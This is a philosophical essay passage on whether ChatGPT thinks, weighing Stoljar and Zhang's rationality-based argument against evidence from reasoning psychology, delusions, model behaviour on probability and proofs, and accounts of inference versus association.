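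Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge by how well Linda fits a stereotype.

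Psychologists pick problems that people are likely to get wrong, so these results don't show how often people reason badly in daily life. The subject matter also makes a large difference. When Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) asked students to check a rule about the legal drinking age, roughly three-quarters solved a problem with the same logical form as Wason's. Participants who fail the original task still understand the instructions and usually see that they must turn over the A. Smithies and colleagues find that even the more pessimistic psychologists accept that people reason well in a fairly wide range of cases. So the experiments refute a requirement of perfect rationality, but not Cherniak's minimum or R1.

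These results are more awkward for Lewis. He thought the principles defining "belief" are platitudes everyone knows, yet the results surprised people, which suggests that everyday psychology overrates human reasoning. His answer is that a state can count as a belief if it comes close enough to playing the role those principles describe.

L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no such experiment could show people to be irrational. In "Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?" (1981), he compared norms of reasoning to grammar. Linguists work out the grammar of English from what English speakers find acceptable, so it would be absurd to say that English speakers in general have the wrong grammar. Cohen thought that norms of reasoning and descriptions of people's underlying competence likewise come from ordinary people's considered intuitions. Apparent mistakes would then be due to something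 interfering with that competence, or to the experimenter applying the wrong norm.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already argued in 1980 that considered intuitions can be bad. Even on reflection, many people endorse the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of black makes red more likely on the next spin. Smithies and colleagues know of no current research programme in the psychology of reasoning that accepts Cohen's view of competence. Cohen's argument would give R1 little support even if it succeeded, since a sound competence does not guarantee that most of a person's actual inferences are correct. It also concerns only the people whose intuitions set the norms, so it does not apply to other kinds of thinker.

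In *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2010), Lisa Bortolotti used evidence from psychiatry to argue that clinical delusions are beliefs, and that philosophers should therefore give up the rationality constraint. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often their spouse, and people with Cotard delusion say that they are dead. They maintain these claims despite overwhelming evidence against them. But they make the claims sincerely, sometimes give reasons for them, and may act on them, for example by attacking the supposed impostor. Bortolotti concluded that delusions explain and predict behaviour much as other beliefs do.

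But these facts also suggest that some rationality remains. Smithies and colleagues describe a patient with Cotard delusion who visited South Africa, noticed the heat, and concluded that since he was dead he must be in hell. Given some familiar beliefs about the afterlife, his premises support his conclusion. Smithies and colleagues also note that Bortolotti herself counts delusions as beliefs partly because they connect with other beliefs, evidence and behaviour, and they doubt that just any connections would be enough. Delusions therefore count against a demanding rationality constraint but are compatible with a minimal one.

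Smithies and colleagues think that even the minimal constraint fails, for a different reason. Some Capgras patients live contentedly with the supposed impostor and show no concern for the missing spouse. On their view, these patients share with the others a disposition to feel convinced that the delusion is true. They then imagine a patient who has only this disposition. His conviction doesn't come from evidence and has no rational influence on his reasoning, actions or even speech. They see no reason to deny that he believes the delusion, and they extend the case to all of a person's beliefs, then to a whole community of such people. Lewis would have to say that nobody in that community believes anything.

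Schwitzgebel rejects cases of this kind. He imagines Daiyu, whose supposed belief that most pearls are white was caused only by watching the sun set for four seconds. She says that most pearls are black, and a white one would surprise her. He thinks it incoherent to insist that she has the belief. Gradual steps from ordinary delusion to total madness do not settle whether belief remains at the end, since losing one hair at a time also leads from a full head of hair to baldness. Much depends on whether a feeling of conviction can be about pearls, or about a spouse, if it has none of the usual connections to them. Smithies and colleagues suggest that the character of the feeling might help determine what it is about, but they leave the theory of content for another occasion.

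They argue against the claim that rationality is part of the concept of belief. Stoljar and Zhang don't make that claim, but they do ask readers to agree that someone who never responds correctly to evidence is better described as not a thinker at all. Anyone who thinks that feeling convinced is enough for belief will refuse, and will want to know whether the person described feels convinced of anything.

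### Likeness to ourselves

Stich doubted that limits of this kind reveal anything important about minds. In his earlier dispute with Dennett, he had suggested that people ascribe beliefs by comparing others with themselves. His *Reply to Egan* describes a later version, on which ascriptions vary with the observer and depend partly on how similar the observer's outlook is to the other's. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), he used this view against rationality requirements. If a creature reasons very differently from us, none of our sentences will capture what it believes, and we stop calling its states beliefs. This shows that it is unlike us, but it might still have internal states that register its surroundings and guide it successfully, and it might even manage better than we do.

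Stich also did not think that our own standards could simply show its reasoning to be worse. Stich (1991) summarises two chapters of the book, in which he argues against judging ways of thinking either by everyday notions such as justification or by their connection to truth. If he is right, "ChatGPT does not think" might mean only that its internal states are too unlike human beliefs for human words to describe. That conclusion would be much less interesting than the one Stoljar and Zhang want.

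Cherniak's dam example suggests a partial answer. If someone's states never lead her to leave a valley that is about to flood, they are useless to her, so the problem is not only that she is unlike the observer. But usefulness and predictability do not require correct inference by human standards. A casino owner can predict that a gambler will bet on red after a run of black, and the prediction depends on the gambler reasoning badly. Smithies and colleagues likewise argue that prediction does not require rationality, since it is enough to know how people go wrong if they do so systematically.

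## How much rationality the argument needs

Philosophers have defended rationality requirements ranging from Cherniak's minimal one to perfect rationality, which no human achieves. Whichever one Stoljar and Zhang adopt, they must use it in both R1 and R2, because together these claims rule out that ChatGPT thinks only if "rational" means the same thing in each. A weaker meaning makes R1 easier to defend but R2 harder to establish.

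### One meaning in both premises

Suppose four subjects each make 100 inferences and get 0, 5, 40 and 60 right. By Stoljar and Zhang's definition, only the subject who gets 60 right is rational. If a few correct inferences were enough, the subjects who get 5 and 40 right would be rational too. None of the four is ideally rational, though an observer could assess the reasoning of all of them.

R1 and R2 would not show that ChatGPT does not think if R1 meant that thinkers get some inferences right and R2 meant that ChatGPT would get most of its inferences wrong. Both claims could be true of a ChatGPT that thinks and gets 40 in 100 inferences right. The table compares four meanings that Stoljar and Zhang could use consistently in R1 and R2.

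| Meaning of "rational" | What R1 claims about ChatGPT, if it thinks | What R2 must then show | How plausible they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to rational assessment | It does something that one can judge as good or bad reasoning. | It does nothing of the kind. | R1 is plausible unless there are thinkers who never reason. Evidence of bad reasoning would count against R2. |
| Some correct inferences | It gets at least some inferences right. | It gets none right. | R1 has its best support here. R2 is very hard to establish, since one correct inference refutes it. |
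| Mostly correct | It gets more than half right. | It gets half or fewer right. | R1 fits most people, but needs an argument for other thinkers. R2 requires some way of counting inferences. |
| Ideal | It gets every inference right. | It gets at least one wrong. | R1 is implausible, since people think and make mistakes. R2 is almost certainly true. |

Stoljar and Zhang's definition puts them in the third row, but their imagined individual belongs in the second. That individual responds correctly to evidence "in no case at all", so it scores 0. Even if it is not a thinker, the example gives no reason to say the same of the subject who scores 40. That subject reasons poorly, but an observer could still work out what it believes and where it goes wrong.

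They could reply that R1 holds only by and large, and that a thinker who scores 40 is unusual. This may be true of the thinkers we know, nearly all of whom are humans or animals. But it is a generalisation from those cases, and the example of an individual who is never right gives it no further support.

A score out of 100 also depends on which inferences one counts. In *Going Whole Hog*, a defence of the view that ChatGPT has a full range of mental states, Cappelen and Dever (2025) make this point about planning. An eight-year-old will nearly always succeed if the tasks are like working out how to eat a candy bar, while even the best planner will fail at a task that takes longer than a lifetime to read. Anyone who claims that ChatGPT would be wrong more often than right has to say which sample of inferences matters and why.

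Stoljar and Zhang might do better to weaken R1 so that it requires only some rationality, and then argue that ChatGPT would get nothing right. Their case for R2 is at least general enough to support this. If ChatGPT always reasoned from beliefs about words to conclusions about the world, and such beliefs never supported such conclusions, it would get nothing right.

### Whether ChatGPT would ever be right

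Gottlieb and colleagues report that Stoljar and Zhang concede that ChatGPT might draw correct conclusions about tokens. A single such inference would refute the claim that ChatGPT is never right. Stoljar and Zhang could count only inferences about the world beyond words, but then R1 would imply that every thinker gets some of those right. A codebreaker who spent a whole life working out which signs follow which would be a counterexample. Signs are also part of the world, so it is unclear why correct reasoning about them should not count.

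Word patterns can also be evidence about things other than words. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks Paris has a 2% chance of being the capital of France. They think the pattern "the capital of France is Paris" is 95% likely to be common in English text if Paris is the capital, and 1% likely otherwise. On learning that the pattern is common, they should raise the chance to about 66%. Other patterns are poor evidence, because people also write fiction and repeat each other's mistakes. But some patterns are good evidence, which is enough to refute the claim that they never are.

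The problem was that ChatGPT would lack beliefs about why people write what they do, and in this example those beliefs supply the 95% and the 1%. Whether this matters depends on what an inference is. Paul Boghossian holds that someone who infers must take their premises to support their conclusion. On his view, if ChatGPT inferred from a pattern in text that Paris is the capital, it would have to take the text as a guide to the facts, which is close to the background belief it supposedly lacks. If it did not, it would not be inferring at all, so it could not be inferring badly. If inference does not require any such attitude, all that matters is whether the premise supports the conclusion, and it often does.

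Cappelen and Dever add that being told something is a way of encountering a fact. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had drawn a marble at random. It put the chance of red at 99.9%. When they added that the marble was small, it lowered the chance of red to 0%. It then said only that the marble was "highly likely" to be blue, which was too cautious. Still, this looks like a correct response to evidence about marbles.

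In October 2026, an OpenAI model carried out a much harder piece of reasoning when it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has a form such as "A or B or not C". According to the hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT, like the truth tables Cherniak discussed, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. The model found a method that, as Aaronson (2026) describes it, takes time roughly proportional to exp(*n*/√log *n*), which eventually grows more slowly than any exponential the hypothesis requires. Lance Fortnow covered the result in his post "The Exponential Time Refutation" (Computational Complexity, 2026).

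The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider confirmed that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, though with a somewhat weaker bound. He also calculated that the algorithm searches exhaustively on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it would not help Cherniak's believer check 138 propositions. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model found and which also has a Lean version.

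A checked proof establishes that certain sentences follow from others, but Stoljar and Zhang's definition is about beliefs, and a textbook can contain valid proofs without having any beliefs. However, their case for R2 assumes that a model's conclusions express beliefs about what they appear to be about, and in a proof the conclusion of one step is usually a premise of a later one. If a lemma expresses the model's belief about 3-SAT, the model can derive the next lemma from that belief. A defender of R2 would have to say that the model never does this and goes back to word patterns at every step, but then it would be very surprising that the steps fit together. The patterns are also unlikely to have favoured the result, since researchers had long relied on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. The defender could say instead that the whole proof is about symbols, but correct inferences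 about symbols are enough to refute "never".

Gottlieb and colleagues give a different reason for caution. A system can have an ability that involves inference without itself making the inferences. The early visual system infers the shapes of objects from ambiguous signals, but the person seeing them doesn't infer anything. Likewise, some process inside a language model might do the reasoning without the model itself reasoning. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the visual system passes on only a result, whereas the model's output includes the steps of the proof.

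None of this shows that either model infers correctly in most cases, because a finished proof leaves out the failed attempts. A system could make thousands of bad inferences for each good one it keeps. The proofs also come from newer models than the ChatGPT of 2024, but Stoljar and Zhang's case for R2 rests on how language models work in general, so it should apply to these models too.

### Reasoning badly and not reasoning at all

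One can ask whether ChatGPT is arational before asking how well it reasons. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that most models are arational after pre-training, the stage at which they learn to predict text. A false belief is defective, but an internal state of a pre-trained model is defective only if it leads to poor predictions of text, and a false picture of the world might sometimes predict text better than a true one. Since text is full of contradictions, there is no reason for a model that has learned it well to be consistent.

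Developers then train models like ChatGPT further, partly by rewarding answers that people rate as truthful. Hofweber and colleagues think this can give the model's states the aim of being true, which would make them beliefs. Norms of coherence would then apply to them, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

To extend this to degrees of belief, they propose a measure based on how a model would answer a yes-or-no question. Let *as(p)* be the total probability it gives to answers that assent to a proposition *p*, and *ds(p)* the total for answers that dissent. Its confidence in *p* is:

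cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to assent, 0.2 to dissent and 0.2 to evasive answers, its confidence is 0.75. The measure assumes that the model's answers match its beliefs, so it does not work for a model that can lie.

Confidence in *p* and in not-*p* should add up to 1, and the philosopher James Joyce argued for this on grounds of accuracy. Suppose a model has confidence 0.7 in *p* and 0.5 in not-*p*. We can score its inaccuracy by squaring the distance of each number from the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one) and adding the squares. If *p* is true, the score is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, and if *p* is false, it is 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74. With confidences of 0.6 and 0.4, the scores would be 0.32 and 0.72. The second pair is more accurate whether *p* is true or false, so a model that aims at truth has reason to prefer it.

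Hofweber and colleagues do not think that norms for changing beliefs in response to new evidence apply to language models yet, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for them. This is awkward for Stoljar and Zhang, who argue that ChatGPT would not respond correctly to its evidence, since it cannot respond badly to evidence if it has none. But Hofweber and colleagues accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and the marble example suggests that a model can get evidence from a prompt in the same way.

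If ChatGPT does reason badly, Gottlieb and colleagues argue, it thinks. They reason as follows:

1. If a subject is being irrational during some period, it is making incorrect inferences during that period.
2. If it is making incorrect inferences, it is making inferences.
3. If it is making inferences, it is thinking.

So a subject that is being irrational is thinking. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang accept the first and third premises. The first follows from what they mean by "irrational", and the third is only the claim that inferring is a kind of thinking.

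To support the second premise, Gottlieb and colleagues point out that a maths teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's work concludes that the pupil inferred badly, not that the pupil made no inference. They also argue that rival theories of inference lead to the same conclusion. On Boghossian's theory, someone can make an inference while wrongly taking a premise to support a conclusion, much as someone can see a straight stick while seeing it as bent. Cameron Buckner counts certain judgements of similarity as inferences, and describes lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed, where the giraffes can't kick them. Gottlieb and colleagues add that a lioness who misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked in the head has still made an inference.

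All three premises are plausible, but they don't refute R1. They imply only that if ChatGPT is irrational, it thinks. Stoljar and Zhang can accept this and still hold that ChatGPT is neither irrational nor a thinker. They would reply that a subject can get any single inference wrong, but not all of them, just as a chess player can make an illegal move but can't make only illegal moves and still be playing chess.

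The lioness fits this reply well, since she can misjudge one riverbed only because she has learned from others. A theory by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum fits it less well. They hold that a transition between thoughts is an inference if it follows a rule that is built into the mind and depends on the thoughts' structure, even if the rule is a bad one. Gottlieb and colleagues give the example of a rule that leads from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "the ground is wet" to "it rained". This rule is invalid, but it would often produce correct inferences by Stoljar and Zhang's definition, because wet ground is some evidence of rain. A better example would be a mind whose only rule led from any belief to its negation, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions do not exclude. Davidson would ask what makes one of that mind's symbols mean "not" when the mind uses it this way, so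 the reply again depends on a theory of content. Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that thinkers get some inferences right.

More broadly, Cappelen and Dever object to treating a system's poor performance as evidence that it has no mind, which they call the "Performance–Existence Fallacy." They asked an early version of ChatGPT for the record for crossing the English Channel on foot, and it named a man who had supposedly done so in 1975. When they then asked whether such a crossing was possible, it said no. But eight-year-olds also contradict themselves and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs. Millière and Buckner urge similar caution about success, since a model can do well on a test and then fail when the wording changes slightly.

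The charge affects R1, which Stoljar and Zhang use to infer the absence of thought from bad reasoning, but not their case for R2, which does not rest on factual errors. Yet Cappelen and Dever accept that a system can perform too badly to count as having an ability, provided that humans pass the test. They imagine increasingly strange answers to a question about the capital of Missouri, from St. Louis to Moscow to "Grilled cheese sandwiches". They say that at some point we would decide that the speaker had not understood the question. This is close to Stoljar and Zhang's judgement about the individual who is never right, and neither judgement supports a threshold of one half.

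### Thought without inference

Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that if language models think, they do so only by association, as when the thought of Paris brings France to mind. They do not believe that ChatGPT reasons badly. An association is neither correct nor incorrect reasoning, so a purely associative thinker would be arational. R2 would then be true and R1 false on any of the four meanings.

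They point out that people already count association as thinking. Someone whose mind jumps from "unscrupulous" to "lawyer" will say the word made them think of lawyers. But that person can also infer, so a defender of R1 could say that association counts as thinking only in a mind that sometimes infers.

Gottlieb and colleagues test which kind of transition a system makes by looking at what can change it. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel sick at the smell for years, even after learning that poison on the fish was to blame. Extinction and counterconditioning can weaken such a link. In extinction, the first thing repeatedly occurs without the second, as when a dog hears a bell many times and gets no food. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to the link, for example by shocking a dog whenever it tries to leave the yard. If only these methods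 can change a transition directly, and reasons cannot, it is probably associative.

Gottlieb and colleagues apply this test to four ways of changing what a language model does:

- **Further pre-training.** A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". Training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, weakens the link. They classify this as extinction.
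- **Training on human ratings.** Low ratings teach a model to stop telling users that their questions are stupid. They classify this as counterconditioning.
- **Changing settings.** Raising a model's "temperature" makes its choice of words more random. They compare this to putting electrodes in someone's brain, which reveals nothing about how the person was thinking before.
- **Chatting.** A user can give the model what looks like a reason, and the model often responds appropriately.

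Chatting is the hardest case for Gottlieb and colleagues. In one of their examples, a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and asks what goes with 4. The model answers 9, as if it had found the rule "double the number and add one". They grant that this looks like learning and not much like association.

They reply that a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay frozen during a chat. They argue that acting for a reason requires believing it, and that a model's beliefs would be stored in its weights. They conclude that a prompt, which cannot change the weights, cannot give the model a new belief and so cannot give it a new reason.

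This is true at most of standing beliefs, which a person keeps while asleep. At the start of their article, Gottlieb and colleagues also count passing judgements as thoughts. Frozen weights do not rule those out, because a model's internal activity changes with every prompt. Millière and Buckner explain that the network builds context-dependent representations of the text layer by layer and uses them to predict the next token. A judgement that the rule is "double and add one" could exist in that activity for as long as the task requires. Similarly, a person with severe amnesia might solve the number puzzle and forget it a minute later, having reasoned from the numbers without forming any lasting belief about them.

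Gottlieb and colleagues could insist that only a standing belief can be someone's reason for doing something, but then they would have to deny that the amnesiac reasons. They could also say that the model makes no judgements, but they would need evidence about its internal activity, which the frozen weights do not provide. In the marble example, one new fact changed ChatGPT's answer from 99.9% to 0%, without any repeated exposure or change of reward.
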